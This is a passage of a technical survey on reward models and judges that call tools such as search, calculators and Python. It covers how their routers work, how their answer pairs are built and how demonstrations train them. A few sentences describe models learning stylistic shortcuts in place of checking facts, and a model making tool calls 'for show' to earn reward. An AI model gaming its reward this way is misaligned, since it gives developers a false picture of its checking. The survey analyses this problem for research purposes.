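The gap also combines two kinds of mistake. The router may have skipped the factuality check, or it may have added a needless constraint check whose score moved the total in the wrong direction. Peng and colleagues do not report how often the router chose each module, so we can't tell how much each mistake contributes. On IFBench, where the likely mistake is a needless factuality check, the gap is at most 2 points in either version. Either the router seldom made that mistake, or the system rescaled the factuality scores and avoided the worst case in the letter example.

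A router that chose perfectly for each pair could score higher than the oracle, which applies one rule to a whole benchmark. Some pairs might have needed both checks or neither.

### RLAR: building the checks as needed

RewardAgent has no module for translations or proofs. RLAR (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds scoring tools to its library for new tasks. It provides the scores for training a language model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. For each item, GPT-5 reads the question, an answer and a reference answer, then either picks a tool from the library or determines that none is suitable. The library initially contains one general reward model.

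RLAR can fill a gap in two ways. It can search Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, for a specialised reward model of up to 10 billion parameters, then download it and write the code to run it. Or it can list up to five ways of scoring the task and write a Python function for the best one, such as one that compares the final number with the reference or runs a program's tests. Of 118 functions it wrote, 112 ran, but this is weak evidence of their quality because a function counted as running if it returned any number on a small made-up example. The search found 21 candidate reward models, 10 of which worked.

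Feng and colleagues also tested the selection step separately, using 400 items from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each item has one good answer and three worse ones. The selector had to predict which of 50 leading reward models would judge the item correctly.

| Method | Items judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 78.4 |
| Best single model | 87.2 |
| Average of two models' scores | 87.4 |
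| GPT-4o as selector | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.1 as selector | 90.4 |
| Perfect selector | 93.5 |

GPT-5.1 achieved about half of the possible improvement over the best single model, a gain of 13 items out of 400. GPT-4o gained about 4 items, which could easily be chance. Most of GPT-5.1's improvement came from mathematics, factual questions and precise instructions, and it did slightly worse than the best single model on safety.

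In training, RLAR's choices were less varied than its design suggests. Reward models handled 96.4% of the calls, and RLAR's default, a general model, handled 52.5%. Mathematics and programming made up about half of the training questions, so RLAR must have scored most of those questions with a reward model even though a program could have checked the answers. This is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that results in mathematics and programming dropped considerably when RLAR could not write its own functions.

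Training with RLAR raised Qwen3-8B's average over the test sets from 29.1 to 47.2, compared with 45.9 when GPT-5 scored every answer itself. When the researchers instead assigned a scoring rule to each type of task by hand, Qwen3-8B reached 44.4. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37.8 to 41.7 with RLAR but fell to 33.6 with the hand-assigned rules. Matching the tool to the task mattered, since results were worse on almost every test when RLAR picked at random from its finished library.

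### Argos: choosing scoring functions for images and video

Argos, which Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, scores answers to questions about images and videos. The model in training has to give coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning, so that Argos can check whether they are where the model places them. A prompted multimodal model then picks from six scoring functions:

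- Two check the coordinates, one in natural images and one in charts, diagrams and screenshots.
- Three compare the final answer with the known correct one. They test for an exact match, a number within 5%, or the same meaning in different words.
- One rates how well the reasoning supports the answer.

When the answer is a point in a photograph, an object detector finds the named object and another model traces its outline. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise.

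The router is instructed to choose one coordinate check, one comparison with the correct answer and, optionally, the reasoning score. This allows only 12 combinations, and the image type and answer format largely determine which one it chooses.

Argos combines the scores with a gate instead of a plain sum:

$$R = \begin{cases} F & \text{if } F < \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha F + \beta G + \gamma Q}{\alpha + \beta + \gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

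Here $F$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $G$ is the share of points that land on their objects, and $Q$ is the reasoning score. In the main training run, the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the threshold $\tau$ were 1, and the weight $\gamma$ was 0.1. A correct answer with three of four points on their objects and a reasoning score of 0.6 gets (1 + 0.75 + 0.06) / 2.1, or about 0.86. A correct answer that scores 0 on both points and reasoning gets 0.48, while a wrong answer gets 0 even if all its points land on their objects.

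RewardAgent adds its scores together, so a high score on one scale can hide a failure on another. Argos's gate prevents this, but it works only because Argos has the correct answer to compare with. RLAR also uses reference answers, but RewardAgent judges without them, as a reward model for open-ended requests usually must.

In a small experiment with about 1,500 training samples, Tan and colleagues compared the full reward with one based only on the final answer. The full reward raised the model's score on BLINK, a visual perception test, from 55.8 to 57.6, and its success rate on simulated household tasks from 13.1% to 14.3%. The score on CounterCurate, a test of left-right and up-down relations, fell slightly, from 82.5 to 81.9. These results suggest that the extra checks help a little, but they don't show that choosing them separately for each sample helps, because no experiment compared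 Argos's router with a fixed set of checks for each type of question.

### What is trained and what is only prompted

None of the three projects trained its router. The projects that trained anything trained only the downstream model, the language model that learns from the scores.

| System | Prompted parts | Ready-made trained parts | Model trained with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent | Router and both modules | ArmoRM | Zephyr-7B |
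| RLAR | Router and tool builders | Downloaded reward models | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Argos | Router | Models that detect, outline and compare | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

RLAR comes closest to learning, since its library grows during training. But GPT-5's weights stay the same, and a bad choice of tool doesn't improve the next one. All three routers depend on the general abilities of their underlying model, which may explain why RewardAgent lost so much more with Llama than with GPT-4o mini.

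### A separate router or one model

In a judge like the one Xu and colleagues trained, a single model makes all these choices. *ARM-Thinker*, a reward model for images and documents, also learns its tool calls and judgments together through reinforcement learning.

A single judge model can choose its checks after reading the answers, whereas RewardAgent's router chooses them from the request. For a birthday poem, the router may reasonably skip the factuality check, even if one of the poems gives the wrong year for the moon landing. A single judge can look up the year when it reads the poem. It can also make a second call if the first output is unclear, whereas RewardAgent's modules run their steps once.

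A separate router makes errors easier to trace. A developer can see which modules ran, what score each one gave and how the scores were combined, and can replace a faulty module without changing the others. With a single judge, the developer can read the trajectory but cannot know how much each tool output affected the verdict. The judge may also run different checks on two answers to the same question, whereas a router that reads only the instruction chooses the same checks for both.

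In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct comparison, running Skill-RM, RewardAgent and an ordinary judge on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. Skill-RM is one prompted judge with a written procedure and a collection of rubrics, checklists and tools that it opens as needed. For each criterion, it records what it observed and how the answer did, and then gives its verdict.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
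|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.3 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary judge with a Python tool | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary judge with all resources in its prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

With this stronger model, RewardAgent did worse than the ordinary judge, most likely because its set of modules is narrow. Peng and colleagues had tested it only on chat, knowledge and instruction-following pairs, but these benchmarks also include mathematics and programming. If neither module applies, the verdict comes from ArmoRM, a small model from 2024, and Qwen3.5-27B's own judgement is not used. The result is therefore stronger evidence against RewardAgent's particular parts than against routing in general. Chen and colleagues also ran RewardAgent themselves and had an interest in beating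 it.

Skill-RM scored 2.3 points higher than the ordinary judge. Adding only the Python tool made almost no difference, and putting all the resources in the prompt at once lowered the average by 2.9 points. The gain therefore seems to depend on the judge opening only the resources it needs. Like the routers, though, Skill-RM relies on a capable model and a hand-curated procedure.

A developer with a narrow task may not need a router or a judge that picks its own tools. If every request has a word limit and a required format, the system can run the instruction module every time, as in the oracle setting. If requests vary more, a developer could train the router by running every module on labelled pairs and recording which ones corrected a wrong verdict. Peng and colleagues list a better router as future work, and their Llama results suggest that it could help more than a better module.

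## Building answer pairs that cannot be judged without checking

A judge learns when to call a tool from its training pairs, so in some of them, choosing the better answer must depend on a fact that the judge can't verify by reading alone. Ordinary preference data contains few such pairs. Between 2023 and 2025, four projects built their own by writing wrong answers to match right ones, sorting a model's answers with a program, or hiding a document from the model that answers. These methods can leave traces in the text that a judge may learn to recognise instead of checking the facts.

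### Why ordinary pairs teach little

If a judge already gets a pair right by reading, a tool call can't improve the verdict, so training gives the judge no incentive to make one. Suppose that 10% of the pairs in a dataset need a check, and that calling a tool raises the judge's accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 90% but lowers it by 2 points on the others. A judge that always calls the tool then gains 4 points overall from the pairs that need a check and loses 1.8 from the rest. Random differences between attempts could easily hide this net benefit of 2.2 points during training. If half the pairs need a check, the net benefit rises to 19 points.

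Reward models seem to need only the first part of each answer to learn from ordinary pairs. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets with the answers cut short. Keeping the first 40% or 50% of each answer made little difference to accuracy on RewardBench and sometimes raised it, and keeping 25% or 33% lowered it only slightly. So mistakes near the end of an answer can't have decided many of the labels. A false claim near the start might still have mattered, but these models had no way to look it up.

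*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) and *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on features that merely tend to accompany better answers, such as length. Shortcuts cause a further problem for a judge with tools, because it doesn't learn to check answers if it can earn the reward without checking.

### Writing a wrong answer to match a right one

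Many datasets give a right answer for each question but no wrong answer to compare it with. To train Themis, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 such questions with their right answers and told it to write wrong answers that looked just like the right ones. The questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K, encyclopedia questions from Natural Questions, and questions in seven languages from MLQA. The team then edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure.

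For programming questions, the wrong answers were model-written programs that failed the tests. The team wrote weather and calendar questions by filling in templates, such as a request for the humidity in a given city on a given date. They took the right answer from a weather service and altered it to make the wrong one. Pairs for the search tool came from WebGPT Comparisons, an existing set of human preferences. The whole dataset has 13,604 training pairs and 1,469 test pairs.

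To measure what the tools added, Li and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Vicuna. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly when they trained a separate model for each tool.

| Type of pair | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Encyclopedia questions | 93.3 | 95.1 |
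| Weather | 86.1 | 100.0 |
| Programming | 85.2 | 99.5 |
| Calendar | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| Calendar and weather combined | 79.2 | 99.3 |
| Search (human preferences) | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| Questions in seven languages | 34.3 | 88.4 |

On school mathematics, the reward model judges only one more pair correctly out of 154 when it has a calculator. Without one, it gives a bare score and still gets nearly all the pairs right. A small model from 2023 is unlikely to have solved that many problems before scoring. It more likely learned to recognise GPT-4's writing, because people wrote the right answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and matching the punctuation leaves other differences in style.

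The weather result is even harder to explain as genuine judgment, because no model can work out the humidity in Sydney on a particular day. Some of the altered values may have been implausible, or the test questions may have been close copies of training questions, since both came from the same lists of cities and dates. The pairs in seven languages show the largest benefit from a tool, but 34.3% is an odd score for a model trained on similar pairs, because guessing would give 50%. The training and test pairs may have differed in some way.

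Only the search pairs came from ordinary human preferences, and the tool did not reliably help with them. When Li and colleagues trained one model on all the tools together, Themis scored 64.9% on these pairs and the conventional model scored 72.4%, a difference of about ten pairs. They suggest that this group was hard to learn because the questions came from mixed sources, including Reddit.

Themis later scored close to chance when other groups tested it on their own data. This could have several causes, but we would expect this result if Themis had learned patterns specific to one dataset.

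*ARM-Thinker* applies the same method to images and documents. Its training questions came with right answers and covered details in photographs, facts in multi-page documents, and instructions about images. GPT-4o-mini wrote a related but flawed answer to each. One question asks for the zip code for mailing a complaint form, and the two answers, 89104 and 89706, both look plausible. The untrained model chose 89104. The trained judge retrieved several pages, found the postal address on page 5 and correctly chose 89706.

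*ARM-Thinker* then removed pairs whose answers were too similar, so that each remaining pair had a clear contrast. This may have removed some of the most useful pairs. For example, two long answers that differ only in a zip code are very similar, but a judge can't tell which is correct without the document.

Next came a difficulty filter. The base model judged each item five times, and the team dropped any item that it got right every time. They applied the filter again at each later stage of training. If the model has a probability $p$ of judging an item correctly, and its attempts are independent, the chance that the item survives is

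$$1 - p^5$$

An item that the model gets right half the time, as it would by guessing, passes the filter 97% of the time, and one that it gets right 80% of the time passes 67% of the time. The filter therefore removes little except the easiest items. It also measures difficulty in general, which can come from long reasoning or a wrong label, and a tool for cropping images would fix neither.

The team took more care to prevent shortcuts in their test set, ARMBench-VL, than in their training set. For the test set's image and document questions, a single large model wrote both the right and wrong answers, in a similar style and length and with no hints about which was correct. In the training set, the right answers came from existing datasets and the wrong ones from GPT-4o-mini, so a judge could have learned to tell the two sources apart.

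On ARMBench-VL, the base model scored 46.1% without tools. The trained judge scored 59.2% with its tools switched off and 64.6% with them on, so about 13 of the 18.5 points it gained did not depend on calling a tool during the test. Since most of the test answers match in style, much of that 13-point gain may come from better judging rather than from a shortcut based on style. Similarly, *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that its procedure for having a model check mathematical solutions brought a substantial improvement without tools, and that Python added more.

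### Sorting sampled answers with a checker

Xu and colleagues collected mistakes that models made while trying to be right, rather than asking a model to be wrong on purpose. They used these mistakes for TIR-Judge, the judge that counted the Os in the first section's example. They began with mathematics and reasoning questions that had known solutions, and with instructions that a program could check, such as to include a certain keyword. Four open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families answered each one twice. A program checked each answer against the solution or the instruction, and the team paired answers that passed with answers that failed.

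They added pairs from existing preference datasets on programming, helpfulness and safety. The final collection has 26,361 items:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,036 |
| Programming | 6,472 |
| Helpfulness | 4,000 |
| Other reasoning | 3,590 |
| Checkable instructions | 3,263 |
| Safety | 1,000 |

Xu and colleagues removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with any of their test benchmarks. From the helpfulness data, they kept only pairs in which the human labeller had called one answer clearly better. Each listwise item has three to five wrong responses, and the final answer in each must differ from the correct one. They added this rule to prevent what they call trivial shortcuts.

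The same four models wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a judge can infer less from which model wrote an answer than it can in Themis's data. It may still infer something, since the strongest of the four probably wrote more of the right answers. A judge can also solve many of these problems in writing and compare its result with the two answers, which is a good way to judge but gives it no practice with Python.

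Xu and colleagues tested this by training a second judge with the same data and settings but without code execution. The judge with Python was consistently more accurate on reasoning and checkable instructions, while the judge without it was slightly better on chat and safety. Of the comparisons in this section, this one best isolates the effect of the tool.

During reinforcement learning, TIR-Judge attempts each item eight times, and the training method discards items on which all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong. This is also a difficulty filter. It saves computing time, but it doesn't select pairs that need a tool, because the judge has Python during these attempts. The filter can discard a pair that is impossible to judge by reading but easy to judge with a short program, and keep one that is moderately hard either way.

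### Hiding the source document

Long factual answers are expensive for people to compare, and little paired data existed for them. For OpenReward, Hu and colleagues produced such pairs without human labels:

1. They sampled a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a research paper.
2. A strong language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, read it and wrote a question that made sense by itself.
3. A language model answered the question with the document in front of it. This became the better answer.
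4. The same model answered again from the question alone. This became the worse answer.

The process produced over 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The training answers average 582 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 49 in Themis's data, so an error can appear among many correct statements.

The same model writes both answers, one with the source document and one without it. This removes authorship as a clue, but the lack of a document can still show in the text. One sample question asks how a certain classifier handles the genres of French literary texts. The worse answer opens with "The provided information does not discuss" and then answers from general knowledge. The better one names the competition that set the task, a detail missing from the question. Anyone could guess which answer was written with the paper, without searching for it.

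The results for RM-R1, the judge without tools that Hu and colleagues continued training on these pairs, show how far reading alone could go.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 before this training | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.17 |
| RM-R1 trained on the pairs, no tools | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.00 |
| OpenReward (7 billion parameters), with search | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.33 |

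A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that a judge can settle a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 68.00% implies that RM-R1 could settle about 36% of the pairs from the text, and 91.33% implies that OpenReward could settle about 83%. A judge can therefore decide some pairs without searching, especially the scientific ones. These decisions need not all be shortcuts, because a vague or muddled answer may deserve to lose, but even the sound ones don't teach a judge to search.

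The 23-point gap is only a rough measure of what search contributed. RM-R1 had already been trained extensively as a judge, whereas OpenReward started from a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A better-tuned judge without tools might find more clues in the text, which would narrow the gap. OpenReward can use the same clues, so it may have reached some correct verdicts without needing its search results.

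### Whether the tool holds the answer key

A pair can also be too easy for a judge that does call its tool. Themis's weather tool draws on the same kind of data that supplied the right answers, so the judge only has to compare two values. *ARM-Thinker*'s document tool searches only the document named in the question and returns up to five pages by default, so the evidence is always available. This is realistic for questions about a particular file, but it gives the judge no practice with missing or scattered evidence.

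For OpenReward, the answer depends on its search indexes, which cover a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of research papers called LitSearch, and the medical database PubMed. It is unclear from Hu and colleagues' description whether these indexes contain the documents used to write the pairs.

If the source documents are searchable, the judge can find the passage behind the better answer and choose whichever answer resembles it. That is much easier than checking two answers written by people who had read neither the passage nor each other's answers. If the source documents are missing, some pairs require a check that the tool can't perform, and training then rewards lucky guesses. Scores of 90% or more in all three subjects suggest that search usually returned something useful, but they can't show whether it was the source itself.

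A developer could record how often the judge retrieves an answer's source document, then rerun the test with the source documents removed from the index. If accuracy falls sharply, the judge has mostly learned to match answers to their source.

### Screening a new dataset

None of the four projects used a text-only judge to remove pairs before training. A developer could combine their methods as follows.

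1. **Separate the data by source.** Pairs from the same document, question or template should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a judge may remember an answer that it appears to have checked.

2. **Train a judge without tools on the pairs.** Prompting one isn't enough, because a judge has to see many pairs before it learns their clues. RM-R1 scored 54.17% on Hu and colleagues' pairs before training, and a developer who stopped there would have thought that reading gave almost nothing away. To cover the whole dataset, the developer can train on four-fifths of it, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat this five times.

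3. **Remove the pairs that this judge reliably solves.** A single verdict is a poor guide, because a guess is right half the time. With 27,000 pairs and 68% accuracy, removing every pair that the judge got right once would delete 18,360 pairs, and by the simple model above about 8,640 of those would be lucky guesses. It is safer to collect several verdicts with the answers in both orders, and to remove only the pairs that the judge gets right every time. Even then, a judge with a steady preference for long answers will "solve" every pair in which the better answer is longer.

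4. **Train another text-only judge on what is left.** Its accuracy on unseen pairs should be close to 50%. If it is much higher, either a clue remains or the removal has created a new one. When a filter deletes the pairs in which the longer answer is better, for example, a judge can learn to pick the shorter one. Liu and colleagues offer another check. They alter pairs in ways that keep the meaning and give less weight in training to those where the model's preference is sensitive to the change.

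5. **Check that the tool can settle the remaining pairs.** If a strong judge with the tool never gets a pair right, the label may be wrong or the evidence unavailable. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), which includes a recipe for training a search agent, the developers dropped groups of questions that a test model almost never solved. They also required at least two successful tool calls before an answer could earn a positive reward. As they acknowledge, a model can still recall the answer from memory and make the calls for show, so a rule of this kind doesn't replace screening the data.

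6. **Add pairs that need no tool, and mark them.** A judge that sees only pairs requiring a check has no reason to learn when to stop calling. Helpfulness and safety questions make up 19% of Xu and colleagues' data, and they found that mixing tasks with and without tools helped the judge generalise. Ordinary chat pairs are a better source than the pairs removed in step 3, some of which the judge solved only through clues. For agents that answer questions, the method in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the model once without tools, marks each question it gets right as needing no search, and later gives less credit to attempts that search on those questions. A judge choosing between two answers would need several runs to earn the same mark, since it can be right once by luck.

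## Teaching tool calls by demonstration

A labelled pair shows a judge which answer is better, but not which tool to call or what input to give it. A demonstration supplies these steps in a recorded trajectory that the judge learns to imitate. Li and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Baidu, brought this method to reward models with Themis, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Themis learned from demonstrations alone, whereas some later judges imitate several thousand trajectories and then switch to reinforcement learning.

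### The five stages of a trace

Themis scores one answer at a time and writes a trace before each score. One published trace concerns a school mathematics problem in which Karlee has 100 grapes and three-fifths as many strawberries, and gives each of two friends a fifth of each kind of fruit. The answer under review is that she has 94 pieces of fruit left, but the correct number is 96.

1. **Thought.** Themis considers whether it needs a tool. Here it writes that it will check the arithmetic with the calculator.
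2. **Action.** It names the tool and fills in the arguments, in this case the six equations in the answer.
3. **Observation.** The calculator returns its output, which says that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34.
4. **Rationale.** Themis sums up the evidence and concludes that the final answer is wrong.
5. **Reward.** Themis outputs a score through the same kind of added layer as a conventional reward model.

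If one call is not enough, Themis repeats the first three stages before it writes the rationale.

Themis reaches the right conclusion in this example, but its rationale misinterprets part of the calculator's output. The rationale says that the answer has the wrong number of grapes as well as strawberries, when the output shows an error only in the number of strawberries.

### How GPT-4 and people produced the traces

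Most of the traces came from GPT-4 working in two roles. As the "tool agent", it read a question and one answer, then wrote the thought and the action. A person ran the tool and recorded the output. As the "rationale agent", GPT-4 read everything so far and wrote the rationale. For weather and calendar questions, Li and colleagues generated the traces with fixed rules.

The seven tools were a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, Google search, Wikipedia search, a weather service and a calendar that does date arithmetic. Some questions need two tools in a row. To find the weather in a city ten days after a given date, for example, Themis has to get the new date from the calendar and pass it to the weather service.

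The team discarded any trace that had an invalid format, took more than three steps, contained no relevant tool call or returned an output that their software could not parse. Because they removed traces without a call, the remaining ones show how to use a tool but not when to avoid using one. Li and colleagues say that a reward model should learn this from pairs that need no tool, but every group of pairs in their dataset involves a tool.

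### The training loss

Themis learns to rank answers and to imitate traces at the same time. Its loss adds the two objectives together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)} \big) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} \right)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$, is the usual pairwise ranking loss, except that each score depends on the trace as well as the question and answer.

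The other terms measure how well the model predicts the text of the demonstration, one token at a time. If it gives the next token probability $p$, the loss for that token is $-\log p$, which is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)}$ covers the thought and action for call number $t$, and $T$ is the number of calls.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)}$ covers the output of that call.
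- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ covers the written rationale.
- $\alpha$ sets the weight of imitation relative to ranking. It is 1 for Themis, and setting it to 0 gives a conventional reward model.
- $\beta$ and $\omega$ are switches that can be 0 or 1. With $\beta = 0$, the model still reads the tool outputs but does not learn to predict them. With $\omega = 0$, it does not learn to write the rationale.

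The full version of Themis sets both switches to 1. During training, Li and colleagues blanked out 1% of the tool outputs at random so that the model would learn to handle tool failures.

### What Themis gained from its tools

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a single model on the pairs for all the tools and compared it with a conventional reward model trained on the same pairs. The last two columns of the table show Themis with one of the switches off. Scores are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly.

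| Type of pair | Training pairs | Conventional model | Themis | No loss on outputs | No loss on rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 320 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| School mathematics | 877 | 94.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.8 |
| Weather | 476 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Programming | 486 | 88.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Translation | 1,682 | 33.7 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Wikipedia search | 5,399 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
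| Google search | 3,932 | 72.4 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Calendar, then weather | 432 | 81.3 | 99.3 | 73.5 | 68.7 |
| All pairs | 13,604 | 75.6 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 |

Themis ranked about 260 more test pairs correctly than the conventional model, and about 172 of them were translation pairs. The conventional model did much worse than guessing on these pairs, which makes the overall gain look larger than it would against a sounder baseline. Without them, the conventional model would score about 86% and Themis about 94%.

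The drop on Google search may be partly due to chance, since the test has only 134 such pairs. Li and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,400 pairs from the same source, after adding more of this data and 50,000 ordinary chat pairs to the training set. Themis scored 69.5% and the conventional model scored 66.7%.

### What the ablations show

Removing the loss on either tool outputs or the rationale lowered scores most on questions that need two tools. These questions account for essentially all of the drop in the overall score without the tool-output loss, and about three-quarters of the drop without the rationale loss. Both versions also did worse on these questions than the conventional model, which had no tools.

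Li and colleagues do not explain why learning to predict tool outputs helps here. Predicting the calendar's output may give the model practice in date arithmetic, which it needs to send the right date to the weather service. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the team trained a separate model for each tool, the loss on outputs also raised accuracy on Google search from 64.5% to 76.1%.

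LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, worked less well for the small model. With LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter Themis scored 82.6% overall and 58.3% on the two-tool questions. A 33-billion-parameter version scored 90.7% with LoRA and 95.2% with full training.

Themis also needed more passes through the data than the conventional model, which did best after one. The total number of tool calls first rose and then fell, while the number of incorrect calls gradually declined. This suggests that Themis first learned to produce calls and then to drop the faulty ones. These counts are weak evidence about needless calls, because a correct call can still be unnecessary.

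Themis used Google search more than any other tool, which Li and colleagues compare to people's habit of using search engines. The training data may also have encouraged this, since 69% of its pairs use Google or Wikipedia searches.

### Demonstrations as a first stage

In later systems, demonstrations mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce behavior that sometimes succeeds. A model that cannot write a valid tool call has few successes to learn from. *ProMSA* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images by searching, describes early attempts that often earn no reward because the calls are malformed. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, a short round of demonstrations helped at least as much as reinforcement learning alone.

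Xu and colleagues used this approach for TIR-Judge-Distill, one of the two versions of their judge. They gave Gemini-2.5-Flash a Python interpreter and had it judge items from their training data, generating many trajectories. They then used rejection sampling, keeping only the trajectories that ended in a correct verdict. This left about 10,000 trajectories and cost roughly $130 in Gemini fees. The student models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on these once before starting reinforcement learning.

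The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher and learned from its own successful attempts. The table compares the two versions on pairwise judging after reinforcement learning.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | IFBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, with Gemini's demonstrations | 71.3 | 73.7 | 87.7 |
| 4B, without a teacher | 76.3 | 70.3 | 86.7 |
| 8B, with Gemini's demonstrations | 73.0 | 74.3 | 87.9 |
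| 8B, without a teacher | 75.7 | 68.9 | 89.1 |

Gemini's demonstrations helped with instruction following, which IFBench tests, but the judges without a teacher did better on PPE Correctness. The 8B judge made more syntax errors in its code with demonstrations (3.65%) than without them (1.20%). Xu and colleagues recommend demonstrations when the teacher is clearly better than the student at the task, or when the student lacks a specific skill such as writing calls in the right format.

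*ARM-Thinker* also begins with demonstrations. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, handled tools badly before training. On V*, a test of small details in photographs, its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.3% when it could use tools. The developers therefore had stronger vision-language models judge the training items with the same tools, and kept the trajectories that had the right format, reached the correct verdict and called the tools successfully.

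The supervised stage used about 46,000 examples. Roughly 40,000 were general comparisons of answers about images, from an existing dataset called LLaVA-Critic. The other 6,000, only about 13% of the total, came from sources chosen to teach tool use: 4,000 from a dataset for zooming in on images, 1,000 from one for checking instructions and 1,000 from one for searching documents.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the judge learned to call tools. Its method section describes demonstrations with explicit tool calls, but its discussion of results says the judge learned purely from rewards. The description of the training data supports the first account. The reported experiments don't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

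A developer can also give the teacher help that the student will not have. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to develop machine-learning programs. It gave its teacher, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a prompt with advice on which diagnostic tools to call for each task, then removed the advice before training the student on the trajectories. The student therefore had to learn to choose those tools without the advice.

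### Why newer systems mask tool outputs

Themis learned to predict the outputs of its tools, but most newer systems leave them out of the loss. Developers call this masking. In simplified form, the loss on a demonstration becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the judge generated the token and 0 if a tool returned it. The tool's tokens remain in $w_{<t}$, the text before position $t$, so the judge still conditions on them and learns to use them.

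In the example of the letter with 58 Os, the judge has to learn to write the counting code and interpret the result. It does not have to predict "58", because the interpreter supplies that number. Without a mask, training would also train the judge to predict the number, which it could do by memorising the example. Xu and colleagues therefore mask the interpreter's output, which they say also makes training more stable.

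Long tool outputs can also dominate the loss. If a judge writes 300 tokens and receives 3,000 tokens of search results, and every token counts equally, 91% of the tokens in the loss are text that the judge will never have to write. *AgenticOCR* (2026), which trains a model to read selected parts of documents, calls masking tool outputs standard practice for agents and says that it focuses learning on decisions. *ActICL* (2026), a method for agents that gather their own examples, also excludes tool outputs from the loss.

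In the Themis ablations, accuracy fell when Li and colleagues turned off the loss on tool outputs, which is evidence against masking. But many of Themis's tools return short, predictable outputs, and its two-tool questions come from templates. On a small set of unseen chat pairs, the version without this loss did slightly better. Xu and colleagues do not report a comparison with and without the mask, so the case for masking judges' tool outputs rests more on reasoning than on direct tests.

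Predicting outputs makes sense when the aim is to stop using the tool. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model to simulate the outputs of image tools and gradually replaces the real outputs with simulated ones. This can work because the image already contains the evidence, whereas a judge cannot simulate a search for a fact it has never seen.

### What a judge copies from its teacher

The imitation loss treats every token the teacher wrote as correct. If the teacher runs the same check twice, the student learns to run it twice too. Xu and colleagues noticed that Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes made too many calls and never reached a verdict. Their filter would remove those trajectories, but it could still keep one that reached a correct verdict after two needless calls. They describe the filter only as a test of the verdict, although their formula may also limit the number of calls and exclude trajectories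 with code errors.

These habits can survive reinforcement learning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ASTER*, using models that solve competition mathematics problems with Python. They sorted demonstrations by the number of tool calls, trained the same model on different subsets and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The version trained on 4,000 demonstrations with at least nine calls each finished with the highest accuracy, while the one trained on 22,000 demonstrations with at most one call each finished with the lowest.

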